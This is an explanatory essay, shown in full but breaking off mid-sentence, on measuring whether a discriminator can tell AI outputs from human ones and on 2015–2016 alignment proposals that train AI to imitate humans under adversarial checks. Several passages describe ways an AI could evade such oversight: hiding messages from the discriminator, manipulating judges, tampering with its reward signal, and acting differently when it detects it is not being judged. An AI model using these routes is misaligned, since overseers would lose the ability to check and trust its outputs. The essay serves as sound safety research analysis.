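# Indistinguishability from human outputs, judged by a trained discriminator, as a test of AI safety

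## What does it mean that a discriminator cannot tell an AI's output from a human's?

A person and an AI each answer the same question, "Does this email need a reply today?" A second program, the discriminator, then sees one of the two answers, unlabeled, and must guess whether the person or the AI gave it. If the discriminator trains on thousands of such answers and still does no better than chance, the AI's answers are indistinguishable from the person's, at least to that discriminator.

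In 2015 and 2016, several writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, proposed training AI systems with this guessing game to keep them safe. The answering program would score points for fooling the classifier, the classifier would score points for guessing correctly, and both would improve until the classifier could only guess at random. The writers reasoned that people at their desks very rarely do anything catastrophic, so a program that behaves just as they do should very rarely do so either. *Against mimicry*, a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, summarises the hope that such a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", then criticises it. How far this reasoning holds depends on what "cannot tell" means, and people use the phrase in several different senses.

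The *generator* is a program that learns to produce outputs like those of a person, the *demonstrator*. The *discriminator* is a classifier that guesses which of the two produced an output. The names "generator" and "discriminator" come from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 technique that trains the same two roles against each other. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes this setup for questions with written answers. In its example, if people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they receive and the generator cannot, a discriminator that checks the solutions will catch the generator.

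The training aims for *human imitation*, meaning that the generator's outputs should follow the same distribution as a human's outputs in the same situation. Imitation in a looser sense was already common. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy the people who label images, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers.

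*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes an earlier version of this guessing game. An interrogator puts written questions to two hidden players and must work out which is which, and a machine then takes one player's place. Turing's judge is a person rather than a trained discriminator, and he offered the game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", so it concerns intelligence rather than safety.

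### Why the test concerns a distribution

A single answer is weak evidence of whether the person or the program gave it. In the example, both sometimes answer "yes" and sometimes "no", so either answer could have come from either of them. The person and the program each have a distribution, which is a list of possible outputs with their probabilities, and the test compares the two distributions.

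Every output of a generator can look human even when the distribution of its outputs is nothing like a human's. Suppose people draw their sentences with equal probability from some large set, and a generator always writes the same sentence from that set. A person might well have written that sentence. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, point out that a judge who knows how people write, but not how the generator writes, will make as many mistakes on this generator as on a perfect one.

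The researchers also measured this effect by combining crowdworkers' ratings of how typical sentences were with the model's own probability for each sentence. This let them estimate how often the best possible discriminator would err, on a scale from 0 (perfectly distinguishable) to 1 (indistinguishable). For a system that writes news headlines, they lowered the temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its likeliest words. The score from human ratings alone rose from 0.58 to 0.92, but the combined score fell from 0.53 to 0.26. Individual headlines had become more human, but the system had lost so much variety that its output as a whole was easier to distinguish from human-written headlines.

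Schnell (2026) notes in *Who Wrote This?* that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a mathematician's proof of a lemma and a schoolchild's exam answer do not come from the same source. "Indistinguishable from a human" therefore has to mean indistinguishable from a particular person or group in a particular kind of situation.

### Total variation distance and the best possible guess

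Write H for the human's distribution and M for the machine's. The *total variation distance* between them, TV for short, is the largest difference between the probabilities that H and M give to any one event, where an event can be any set of outputs. When the possible outputs form a list, this comes to half the sum of the differences:

TV = ½ Σ |H(x) − M(x)|

If the human answers "yes" 70% of the time and the machine 60%, their probabilities differ by 0.1 for "yes" and by 0.1 for "no", so the total variation distance (TV) is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

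This number fixes how well any discriminator can do on one output. Schnell gives the standard argument. Let a coin toss decide whether the human or the machine answers, and grant the discriminator perfect knowledge of both distributions. On seeing an output x, its best guess is whichever source produces x more often. The chance that x comes up and the guess is right is then ½ max{H(x), M(x)}, and the overall accuracy is the sum of this over all outputs. Since the larger of two numbers a and b equals ½(a + b + |a − b|), and since each distribution sums to 1, the sum works out as

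best accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

In the example, the best rule is to guess "human" on a yes and "machine" on a no. This rule is right 70% of the time when the human answered and 40% of the time when the machine did. The average is 55%, which matches the formula. More training data or a larger network can bring a poor discriminator up to 55% but no higher, because the answer contains no further information about who gave it.

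The formula assumes that human and machine outputs are equally common. Whoever runs the training can arrange that, but the assumption will often be false if the discriminator is later used as a filter. Schnell gives the example of a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human essays and machine essays. If only 1% of 10,000 essays come from a machine, the detector flags about 95 of those and about 495 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged essays are machine-written.

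The accuracy formula can also be used in reverse, to put a lower bound on TV. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves that, for any classifier, TV is at least twice the expected accuracy minus 1, so an expected accuracy above 50% proves that the two distributions differ. Hashimoto and colleagues estimated a discriminator error of 43% for a language model writing single news sentences, which means an accuracy of 57% and a TV of at least about 0.14. But a discriminator with 50% accuracy shows only that TV is at least zero, which is true of any two distributions, so its failure does not by itself prove that the distributions are similar.

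### KL divergence

Another common measure, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, captures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another:

KL(H‖M) = Σ H(x) ln( H(x) / M(x) )

Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, explains Kullback-Leibler divergence through likelihood. The probability that the machine would produce a very long run of the human's answers shrinks with each further answer. The divergence measures how much faster it shrinks than the probability of the same run under the human's own distribution. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match exactly, and it can be infinite.

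The order of the two matters. KL(H‖M) is the average, over the human's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier the human was to produce them than the machine. KL(M‖H) takes the corresponding average over the machine's outputs. For the 70% human and the 60% machine:

KL(H‖M) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.0216

KL(M‖H) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.0226

These are nearly equal because the two distributions are close. Now replace the machine with one that always answers "yes". TV rises only to 0.3, and the best accuracy to 65%. Yet KL(H‖M) is infinite, because the human sometimes says "no" and this machine gives "no" a probability of zero. KL(M‖H) is a modest 0.36. The opposite happens with a machine that produces, however seldom, some output that the human never produces: then KL(M‖H) is infinite while KL(H‖M) barely moves, which is why the order will matter for rare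 outputs. (A symmetric relative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, belongs with generative adversarial networks.)

Pinsker's inequality puts TV at no more than the square root of half the KL divergence, in either order. Here the square root of 0.0216/2 is 0.104, just above the true value of 0.1. So a small KL divergence guarantees that every discriminator does badly on a single output. A tiny TV does not guarantee a small KL divergence, which can even be infinite. Nor does a KL value determine the rate of correct guesses. Samandar, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, stress that KL divergence is an average over many repetitions, and that how often one observation points to the wrong source depends on the whole spread around that average.

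### Three standards of indistinguishability

In the strictest sense, "indistinguishable" means that H and M are identical. TV and both KL divergences are then zero, and no discriminator can do better than chance, however many outputs it sees. Under this standard the safety hope follows almost by definition, since anything the human never does in these situations has probability zero for the machine too. Unfortunately, nobody can check whether an AI meets this standard, because nobody could write down or exactly estimate the distribution of a person's possible essays.

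A weaker standard allows H and M to differ, as long as no test given a certain number of outputs can tell them apart. The best possible accuracy at telling the 70% human from the 60% machine is 55% with one answer, about 63% with ten independent answers from the same source, about 85% with a hundred, and about 98% with four hundred. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, recall the general rule that the number of samples needed to bring the sum of the two error rates below a constant such as 0.1 is proportional to 1 divided by the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between distributions. In the example, this takes roughly 250 answers. For two sources like these, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number, in line with the 1/TV² growth that Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) derive in *On the Possibilities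 of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They conclude that detection is possible whenever TV is above zero, if the tester can collect enough text, as with a social media account that has posted many times.

A claim that two sources are indistinguishable is therefore incomplete without the number of outputs the tester sees. It also depends on what the tester may ask. A discriminator that can choose each question in light of the last answer can steer towards the topics on which human and machine differ most, whereas one that only reads finished essays cannot. Schnell shows that when the discriminator asks questions, the same accuracy formula applies to the whole transcript, with TV taken under the best questioning strategy.

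The weakest standard is that one discriminator, from one training run, fails to separate H from M. This standard can be far weaker than the other two, as cryptography shows. *Computationally secure cryptography* (Wichs and Kiffer, 2017), a set of lecture notes, considers encryption with a key even one bit shorter than the message. There must then be two messages whose encrypted forms have a TV of at least ½, so an ideal discriminator could tell them apart with at least 75% accuracy. But the discriminator in the proof searches for any key that would decrypt the text to a given message, and with long keys no computer could finish the search. Practical encryption depends on the fact that no feasible test can detect the difference between these distributions, even though they are far apart.

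A similar idea applies to text. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, define a discriminator's *advantage* as the difference between how often it flags the model's text and how often it flags real text. They prove that a recurrent neural network, which reads text in sequence, can learn to keep this advantage below any chosen margin by minimising its error in predicting the next word or word fragment. The result holds for every discriminator that examines a limited length of text and stays within a chosen size and running time. A larger discriminator requires a larger model, and the theorem does not cover discriminators above the chosen limits.

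A training run doesn't establish even that, because the theorem covers every discriminator of a given size and training produces only one. Hashimoto and colleagues considered learned discriminators too unreliable for rigorous evaluation because sentences have so many dimensions that learning to classify them well may be about as hard as learning to write them. They add that a judge with only partial information about the outputs may detect a poor model but "cannot certify that it is good".

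The safety proposals of 2015 and 2016 rely on this weakest standard. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the discriminator is an AI system called Eva, and Christiano assumes that Eva learns well enough to tell a player who achieves the task from one who does not. He then argues that if Eva can also recognise catastrophic consequences, it can treat them as a sign that the machine made the decision, which gives the generator an incentive to avoid them. Both steps assume that one trained program will have learned to detect the relevant differences.

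## Who proposed this as a safety measure in 2015 and 2016, and how was it meant to work?

Four people worked out the idea between July 2015 and the middle of 2016: Paul Christiano, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley), and a forum member who wrote as Houshalter. They wrote mostly in blog posts and in comments under each other's posts. Christiano published on his own blog, but Arbital hosts copies that can make his posts look later than they are. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, date his main post, "Mimicry and Meeting Halfway", to 19 September 2015, between Armstrong's two posts on the subject.

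### Armstrong's boxed adviser, July 2015

Armstrong wanted useful advice from an AI that might be far more intelligent than the people asking for it. At the time he was working on *reduced impact*, the idea of rewarding an AI for leaving the world much as it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on. His usual test was whether a powerful future AI could work out from all the evidence that the earlier one had ever run. An AI that passes this test perfectly is harmless but useless, so each of his designs adds what he called a "trick" to let through the one large effect that people want.

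Armstrong (2015), in *The AI, the best human advisor*, described a trick that relies on imitation. GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, dates the post to 13 July. The AI sits in a closed box, where nobody can see whether it is running. It sends out one message and switches itself off, and people then shake the box so that its contents no longer show whether the AI ever ran. The message is still strong evidence that it did. But if the test ignored the message, the AI could put anything in it, including instructions that set off a disaster.

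Armstrong addressed this by putting a human in the box as well, as a *whole brain emulation*, a computer simulation of a person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. If no emulation was available, he suggested using a volunteer willing to die or take amnesia pills at the end. The emulation sends a message if the AI stays silent, so a sensible message from the box is no longer surprising. But the AI then does best by copying what the emulation would have sent, so its owners get nothing that the emulation could not have given them.

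The trick is to compare the AI only with the emulation's successes. In Armstrong's example, people want advice that will earn them ten million dollars within a year. The emulation gets three weeks of thinking time and has a 0.1% chance of producing advice that works, while the AI's advice works almost every time. If the people follow the advice and become rich, the odds that the AI wrote it go up by the ratio of the two probabilities:

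P(rich | AI) / P(rich | emulation) ≈ 1 / 0.001 = 1,000

Someone who began by thinking the AI and the emulation equally likely should now think the AI a thousand times likelier, so under the ordinary test success would reveal the AI. Armstrong therefore asked instead whether, given that the people became rich, anything else shows that the AI was on. Their wealth no longer counts against the AI, because they are also rich in the one case in a thousand where the emulation succeeds, but everything else about the message and its results still counts. The AI has to find a message that makes people rich and that the emulation might also have written. Armstrong reasoned that a sensible person with three weeks to think would almost never write a message that leads to self-replicating machines overrunning the universe, however profitable the message was.

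This selection for success has a price. Write D for the event that the emulation sends a disastrous message, and S for the event that its advice succeeds. Then

P(D | S) = P(D and S) / P(S) ≤ P(D) / P(S)

With P(S) at 0.001, looking only at successes can make a disaster up to a thousand times more likely than among the emulation's messages in general. If one message in a million would make its readers rich by crashing the market, one in a thousand of the successful messages would do so. A commenter under the post made the same point without the calculation, saying that the 0.1% figure trades usefulness against risk, and that a human adviser who would never destroy the universe might still recommend a plan that enriches the client through a market crash or a civil war. Armstrong wanted to restrict the scheme to events with a probability above about 1 in 10,000, because odd things start to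 happen below that.

Another commenter asked why anyone should trust an emulated human, whose intentions could be as bad as an AI's. The reply in the thread was that an emulation, whatever its intentions, is unlikely to be able to write a single message that starts a takeover, provided it doesn't get too much time. The scheme also depends on two estimates of how likely the emulation was to succeed, one made by the AI and one by the imagined future AI that looks back. Armstrong expected the scheme to work if these estimates agree, and left the case in which they differ for later.

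A suggestion in a further comment came close to the proposals that followed. It was to drop the emulation and ask the AI for outputs that mimic humans, since there is plenty of human writing to train on. The AI's goal would be to maximise the probability that a human produced its output, given that the output solved the problem.

### Hugh, Arthur and Eva, September 2015

In his post of 19 September, Christiano looked for a middle way between two methods of directing an AI, without using the box, the emulation or the future observer. One method is to have the AI copy what a human would do. The other is to have it take the action its overseer would rate most highly, which is reasonable for a system too weak to fool the overseer. He expected practical systems to be very strong in some respects and weaker than people in others, so they might be able to manipulate a user but not imitate one.

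In Arbital's copy, the game has three players. Hugh, the human overseer, always performs the task, such as writing an explanation of a given clarity. Arthur, the AI in training, tries only to pass for Hugh and has no other information about the task. Eva, the discriminator, guesses whose output is whose. Hugh also tries to work in a way that Arthur can copy, which is the "meeting halfway" of the title.

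If Eva guesses right, Eva receives 1 and Arthur receives −1. If Eva guesses wrong, Eva receives −1 and Arthur receives 1. When Eva is right with probability a, its average payoff is therefore

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

and Arthur's is the negative of that. For the 70% human and the 60% machine of the earlier example, Eva's best accuracy is again 55% when it sees one answer from each, which earns it 0.1 per round and costs Arthur 0.1. Against an Eva that plays this well, Arthur can get back to zero only by answering "yes" exactly as often as Hugh does.

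If Hugh had to take part in every decision, the AI would save him no work. In the version meant for everyday use, Arthur is given a description of the situation and chooses an action, which the system usually carries out. Occasionally, either at random or because another system suspects an error, the process pauses before the action takes effect. Hugh then studies the situation without seeing Arthur's choice, and he can ask Eva how it will judge before he proposes an action. Eva receives both actions and guesses which one is Hugh's. Arthur always chooses as though the current round will be judged, so a small number of checks should govern all of its behaviour.

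*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano's follow-up on Arbital, explains that if Eva trains only against Arthur's latest strategy, the two could cycle forever, with Eva losing at every turn. A better rule is for Eva to train against all the strategies that have appeared so far, weighted equally. Christiano also thought the method could go far beyond human ability through *bootstrapping*, in which the human demonstrator works with the help of existing AI systems and the next system learns to imitate the result.

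Christiano's main safety claim is that nothing in the game optimises for consequences in the world. Arthur and Eva optimise their scores in a guessing game, and only Hugh considers an action's effects. An AI told to raise a company's profits might search through many plans and choose a fraudulent one because it is the most profitable. Arthur gains nothing from such a search, since a fraudulent plan scores well only if Hugh might have proposed it. Christiano concluded that a "carefully engineered catastrophe" was much less likely under this scheme. He added that the operators could use Eva as a filter and reject any action that Eva classified as probably Arthur's.

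### A chatbot in place of the emulation, October 2015

About three weeks later, Armstrong dropped the emulation too. In *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs*, posted on 9 October, Armstrong (2015) observed that the emulation was needed only to make it credible that something other than the AI had produced the message. For a short message, a chatbot with access to a huge collection of human replies could do this instead. Its builders could specialise it for financial advice by giving it a fixed vocabulary or training it on financial news. The AI would then try to behave like the "luckiest chatbot" by looking for a message that the chatbot might have produced by chance and that also works.

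For some questions, a random choice can replace the chatbot. Suppose people ask which of a thousand stocks will rise most in the coming year. The comparison program picks one at random, so its chance of being right is exactly 1 in 1,000, and nobody has to estimate how often an emulated person would succeed. The AI's entire output is the name of one stock, which carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information. That is far too little for a computer program or an elaborate piece of persuasion. Armstrong later added another option, in which internet users submit answers and the AI picks the best one. If the AI is off, an answer is picked at random instead.

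In the stock example, safety comes from the list being short and written in advance by people, rather than from any resemblance to a human. Ryan Carey, commenting on the post, called multiple choice with options suggested by humans the most obvious way to avoid behaviour unlike a human's. The drawback is that people couldn't list beforehand most of what they want from an AI.

### Christiano's five cases

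In a reply under Armstrong's post, Christiano described the scheme as he understood it. The AI and a human each produce an output, one is printed at random and the other is shredded, and the AI must make the two resulting states of the whole universe indistinguishable to an observer. He thought it more natural to make the outputs themselves indistinguishable to an evaluator.

Comparing outputs instead of whole futures is a large change. Comparing whole futures would reveal any disaster that an output causes, but nobody can do it. An evaluator can easily compare two outputs, but it will detect a disaster only if it can foresee the disaster from the output itself.

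Christiano suspected that Armstrong's machinery served only to keep the AI from affecting the world except through its output. He was not optimistic about preventing side effects by such means, but he thought a lottery over five cases would be a more direct way to try.

| Case | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | The operators do not run the AI. |
| B | 1% | The operators run the AI and shred its output. |
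| C | 1% | The AI and a human each produce an output. The evaluator sees the AI's, and the operators then shred both. |
| D | 1% | The AI and a human each produce an output. The evaluator sees the human's, and the operators then shred both. |
| E | 96% | The operators use the AI's output as intended. |

The AI receives two penalties. One discourages side effects, and it grows with how well a hypothetical observer could distinguish case A from case B. No output survives in either case, so any difference between them must come from running the AI itself, such as a file left on another computer or a signal sent over the network.

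The other penalty grows with the evaluator's ability to distinguish case C from case D. In both cases the AI has run, a human has worked on the same question, and both outputs have gone into the shredder. The cases differ only in whose output the evaluator read, so this penalises an output that does not look like the human's. Christiano argued that if both penalties are large, the AI has to mimic the human and can affect the world only through its output. He pointed out that his version does not require putting a human in a box or killing anyone, and is not limited to what are essentially multiple-choice questions.

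Over 10,000 questions, the human would have to answer about 200, and about 9,600 of the AI's answers would be used. The penalties can influence those 9,600 answers only if the AI cannot tell which case it is in, because an AI that recognised case E could answer however it liked in that case without penalty. The evaluator would also see very few of the AI's answers. If the AI gives a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 questions, the evaluator would see one about once in a million questions.

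### Houshalter's two AIs, 2016

Houshalter (2016), in *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, credited the idea to Armstrong but removed the emulation and the predictions about the future. The comments discuss AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that Google DeepMind announced in January 2016, which fits that date. Houshalter had earlier proposed making an AI use as little computing power as its task required, but decided that a very intelligent AI might still lie and manipulate with little computing power. Houshalter now wanted the AI to solve problems as a human would.

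The proposal uses a generator and a discriminator. The generator must find an answer that has more than a 50% chance of working and looks as if a human produced it. It has no reason to raise that chance further, so it does not optimise endlessly. The discriminator estimates the probability that a human wrote the answer, assuming the answer is correct. Without that assumption, it would identify an AI's solution to a very hard problem merely because the solution was correct. Armstrong had set aside the investors' wealth for the same reason. In the comments, Houshalter explained that the discriminator would train only on correct human solutions.

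Houshalter wanted the discriminator to have more computing power than the generator, so that the generator could not trick or hack it and would have to behave like a human instead. The generator would also run in a box whose only outlets were a text terminal and the discriminator. A commenter objected that hidden messages could get past even a much stronger discriminator.

Houshalter's generator chooses its answer as though the discriminator were going to judge it, whether or not anyone runs the discriminator on that answer. The generator could also aim higher than an average person's ordinary performance, for example by giving the answer a human would give after a year of work, or by moving a robot as a person with long practice would.

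Several commenters doubted that a discriminator could know what humans are able to invent. One thought it would have to simulate the world's most intelligent people and ask them for their best solutions. Houshalter compared the discriminator to a human judge who must decide whether a chimpanzee or a disguised human made a tool. The judge rejects a spear with a neatly knotted cord, because chimpanzees know nothing of knots, and rejects a steel spear at once, but accepts a stick with a roughly sharpened end. The judge needs only a fair idea of what chimpanzees can do, and doesn't have to simulate a chimpanzee's brain. The commenter then asked how a discriminator would have judged AlphaGo a year before it existed. This case is harder than the spears because a discriminator trained on past human work has little basis for judging inventions that no human has made yet but that some human might.

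Another comment concerns Christiano's claim that nothing in the game optimises for consequences. If the generator learns the discriminator's verdicts from a reward signal, it has an incentive to take control of that signal. The commenter wanted the generator to run the discriminator as its own calculation, rather than receive scores from a separate machine. Christiano's claim does need some condition like this, because a system that can get a favourable verdict by tampering need not imitate anyone.

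Christiano, who also joined the thread, thought the idea was good but not new, because people were already trying to do this in apprenticeship learning, where a system learns a task from a demonstrator. Houshalter had noted a parallel with generative adversarial networks, and Christiano replied that the two are "literally the same thing", except that the generator must also succeed at the task.

He saw no reason for that demand, because the discriminator already compares the generator with humans *who succeeded* and can therefore detect a generator that fails. If humans solve a problem with some reasonable probability, the trainers can keep the successful attempts and have the generator imitate those. If humans almost never solve it, the technique will not work well with or without the second goal. The practical limit is the number of attempts needed. At Armstrong's success rate of 0.1%,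 a hundred successful examples would take about 100,000 attempts.

Adding a separate goal of success also brings back a danger that imitation was supposed to remove. Houshalter conceded in the same discussion that the answer most likely to win a human judge's approval might be full of lies and manipulation. Training a generator to win approval pushes it towards such answers, with only the discriminator to counteract this, while training it only to imitate successful people does not. Christiano had doubts about pure imitation for a different reason, because AI systems do tasks in inhuman ways and copying a person may be harder for them than doing the job.

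### Taylor's assessment

Jessica Taylor's page on Arbital, from early 2016, treats the method as one of several ways to train a system to answer questions as a human would. One advantage Taylor lists is that the discriminator can detect outright failure, as with the unsolved Sudoku puzzles. Another is that if an efficient program for imitating the human exists, the generator can score well by running it, however the program works internally. A disadvantage is that the generator may differ from the human in important ways that are hard to detect, such as by hiding messages in pictures. Taylor compares the method with predictive training, which avoids hidden messages but has other drawbacks.

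Later in 2016, MIRI's research agenda included the problem under the name "robust human imitation". Taylor and colleagues suggested giving a system the aim of doing what a trusted human would have done after some time to think. Citing Christiano, they argued that a system which pursued this aim correctly would do no worse than the trusted human would have done with the AI's abilities. This assurance is limited, since a person with the abilities of a very powerful AI could do far more damage than a person without them. They also warned that a careless definition of the aim might reward a system for operating on the human's brain to find out what the person would have done.

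They offered adversarial training as one possible solution, and gave an example of how it could fail. If the discriminator can judge grammar but not content, the generator will learn to write grammatical answers, and training won't push it towards correct ones. The agenda as a whole sets a very high standard. They had in mind guarantees that after a certain period a system makes no significant mistakes, because in some settings a single one could be catastrophic. They did not show that adversarial training could meet this standard, and called for more research into the method's limits.

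### The argument the proposals share

By June 2016, Yudkowsky (2016) had set out the general idea in *Imitation-based agent*, crediting it to Christiano. The AI would output whatever most closely matches what a reference human would do. Yudkowsky wrote that such behaviour is much easier to define with existing supervised learning methods, and that it might remove many of the undesirable behaviours that come from pursuing goals in the world and that the reference human would clearly never show. Christiano, in the post against mimicry on Arbital, granted that imitation rules out these failures in an unusually simple and robust way.

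The designs differ a good deal, but apart from Armstrong's list of stocks they rest on much the same argument:

1. In the situations where the system will work, the human almost never produces a catastrophic output. Armstrong made this more plausible by giving the emulation only three weeks. Houshalter relied on the general observation that humans do not do such things.
2. Training rewards the generator for outputs that pass as human, and gives it no reason to seek other effects on the world. Christiano's game fits this premise best. Armstrong and Houshalter also rewarded success at the task, within limits.
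3. A generator that passes the test produces outputs in nearly the same proportions as the human, and this includes the catastrophic ones. The discriminator must therefore be able to recognise a catastrophic output, which is why Christiano wanted an intelligent Eva and Houshalter wanted a discriminator with the larger computer.
4. The generator behaves in the same way when nobody is judging. Christiano's random checks and Houshalter's threatened test both exist to secure this.

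Therefore the system, once in use, almost never produces a catastrophic output.

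## How is the proposal related to generative adversarial networks and generative adversarial imitation learning?

In his September 2015 post on Arbital, Christiano called his game an elaboration of either generative adversarial networks (GANs) or a form of apprenticeship learning from 2004. Nine months later, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) combined the two. All three methods have both proofs and working programs, while the safety proposals had neither, so the methods show what the guessing game achieves under ideal assumptions and what it has achieved in practice.

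### Apprenticeship learning

A driver weighs speed against distance from the car ahead, choice of lane and other factors, and few drivers could write down how much each one counts. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) let a program learn to balance such factors from a demonstration. They describe each moment of driving, or *state*, by a list of features φ, each between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane or whether it is touching another car. They assume that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of these features, w·φ, where the weights w are unknown.

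A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To describe a policy as a whole, Abbeel and Ng add up the features over a run, multiplying those at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The average of this sum over many runs is the policy's *feature expectations*, μ. The policy's expected reward is then w·μ, so two policies with the same μ earn the same reward whatever the weights are. If the learner's μ lies within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_H, then

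|w·μ − w·μ_H| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ − μ_H‖ ≤ ε

for all weights w of length at most 1. The learner can do almost as well as the demonstrator without anyone finding out what the demonstrator wanted.

The algorithm searches for such a policy in rounds:

1. Start with a random policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
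3. Stop if this margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward with these weights.
5. Add the new policy to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 amounts to training a classifier. Abbeel and Ng point out that a support vector machine, which separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, can do this step if the demonstrator's feature expectations are labeled 1 and those of every earlier policy are labeled −1. Step 4 then searches for a policy whose feature expectations fall on the demonstrator's side of the gap.

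Christiano matched his three players to this algorithm in a post on Arbital. Hugh is the demonstrator, Eva is the support vector machine, and Arthur is the reinforcement learning in step 4. Abbeel and Ng call the weights a reward function, but Christiano preferred to call them a classifier because they are used to recognise human-like performance. He thought the earlier work made two simplifying assumptions, that Eva needs to consider only linear classifiers and that Arthur can always do as well as the human on any linear reward. Arthur therefore always succeeds in the end.

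Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic, and could change lanes or leave the road. One of the researchers demonstrated five styles of driving for two minutes each. In the "nice" style the driver mainly tried to avoid collisions, and in the "nasty" style, to hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds for each style, the researchers picked a policy by inspection, and in every case, including the nasty style, it drove as the demonstrator had.

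The nice driver hit nobody in the 1,200 moments of the recording. The policy that learned from this driver was in collision about 0.0001 of the time, which at ten moments a second is one moment in roughly every 17 minutes of driving. A two-minute recording is too short to show whether the human's own rate was zero or one in 10,000, and a difference of 0.0001 barely changes the distance between the two sets of feature expectations. The guarantee does not help much here either, because it limits the length of the weights to 1. If a collision matters 10,000 times as much as the choice of lane, a gap of 0.0001 in collisions is as bad as driving in the wrong lane all the time.

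The guarantee can also require a lot of data. Suppose the designers use 15 features, as in the simulator, and want 95% confidence that the learner's average shortfall is at most 0.1 per moment, with rewards running from −1 to 1. By Abbeel and Ng's theorem, about 19,000 demonstrated runs are enough. The driving experiment used one run per style. In a separate experiment, on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations than a program that copied the demonstrator's action in familiar squares and moved at random in the others.

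### Why the discriminator trains against every past strategy

In step 2, the classifier has to distinguish the demonstrator from all the earlier policies, and Christiano likewise wanted Eva to distinguish Hugh from all of Arthur's earlier strategies. If Eva trains only on Arthur's latest strategy, the two can get stuck in the endless cycle that Christiano warned of. Suppose Hugh answers "yes" 70% of the time and Arthur starts by always answering "yes". Eva learns to treat "yes" as a sign of Arthur, so Arthur switches to always answering "no". Eva then learns to treat "no" as a sign of Arthur, so he switches back to "yes" and never comes to resemble Hugh.

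Now suppose Eva trains on all of Arthur's strategies so far, weighted equally. After one round of "yes" and one of "no", Arthur's combined record is 50% "yes", which is below Hugh's 70%. Eva therefore treats "no" as a sign of Arthur, and Arthur returns to "yes". Over the next five rounds, the share of "yes" in the record goes to 67%, 75%, 60%, 67% and 71%, and it eventually settles at 70%. Each strategy on its own still answers very differently from Hugh, but a program that picks one of them at random for each question answers almost exactly as Hugh does.

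Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can end in the same way. When it stops, the designers may choose a policy from the list by hand or mix the policies by picking one at random at the start of each run. With the right mixing probabilities, the mixture's feature expectations are within ε of the demonstrator's.

Christiano recommended a refinement called *multiplicative weights*, which also rewards Eva for playing less predictably and has strong guarantees. On Arbital he added that sufficiently capable players might not need the rounds, because they could foresee how the exchange would go and play well the first time.

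### The GAN objective

Abbeel and Ng's classifier sees only the features that its designers chose. In a GAN, a neural network learns for itself what to look for. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, such as an image, and the discriminator D gives each sample x a probability D(x) that it is real. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2014, described it as a contest over one quantity. In the notation used so far, with H for the human's distribution and M for the machine's, this quantity is

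V = Σ H(x) ln D(x) + Σ M(x) ln(1 − D(x))

The discriminator is trained to make V large by giving human samples a probability near 1 and machine samples a probability near 0. The generator is trained to make V small by changing M.

Suppose first that M stays fixed. The discriminator can then choose D(x) separately for each x, so as to maximise H(x) ln D(x) + M(x) ln(1 − D(x)). The slope of this expression is H(x)/D(x) − M(x)/(1 − D(x)), which is zero when

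D*(x) = H(x) / (H(x) + M(x))

For the human who says "yes" 70% of the time and the machine that says it 60% of the time, the ideal discriminator assigns a probability of 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, that a "yes" came from the human, and 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, that a "no" did. Rounding these probabilities gives the best rule from before, which is to guess "human" for a "yes" and "machine" for a "no".

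To see what the generator does against this discriminator, write A for the average of the two distributions, (H + M)/2. Then D*(x) equals H(x)/(2A(x)), and putting this into V gives

V = KL(H‖A) + KL(M‖A) − 2 ln 2

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the mean of these two KL divergences:

JS(H, M) = ½ KL(H‖A) + ½ KL(M‖A)

So V = 2 JS(H, M) − 2 ln 2, and a generator that minimises V also minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is zero only when M equals H, in which case D* is ½ everywhere and the discriminator does no better than chance.

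The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric in H and M and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. In the running example it is 0.0055. For the machine that always says "yes" it is 0.117, although KL(H‖M) is infinite. A bounded measure also gives little weight to rare events. If a machine copies the human perfectly, except that one answer in a million is something the human would never write, KL(M‖H) is infinite but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.35 millionths. Minimising the divergence exactly would still remove this fault, but training that stops just short of the minimum could easily leave it in.

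The derivation depends on three assumptions that no real training run meets:

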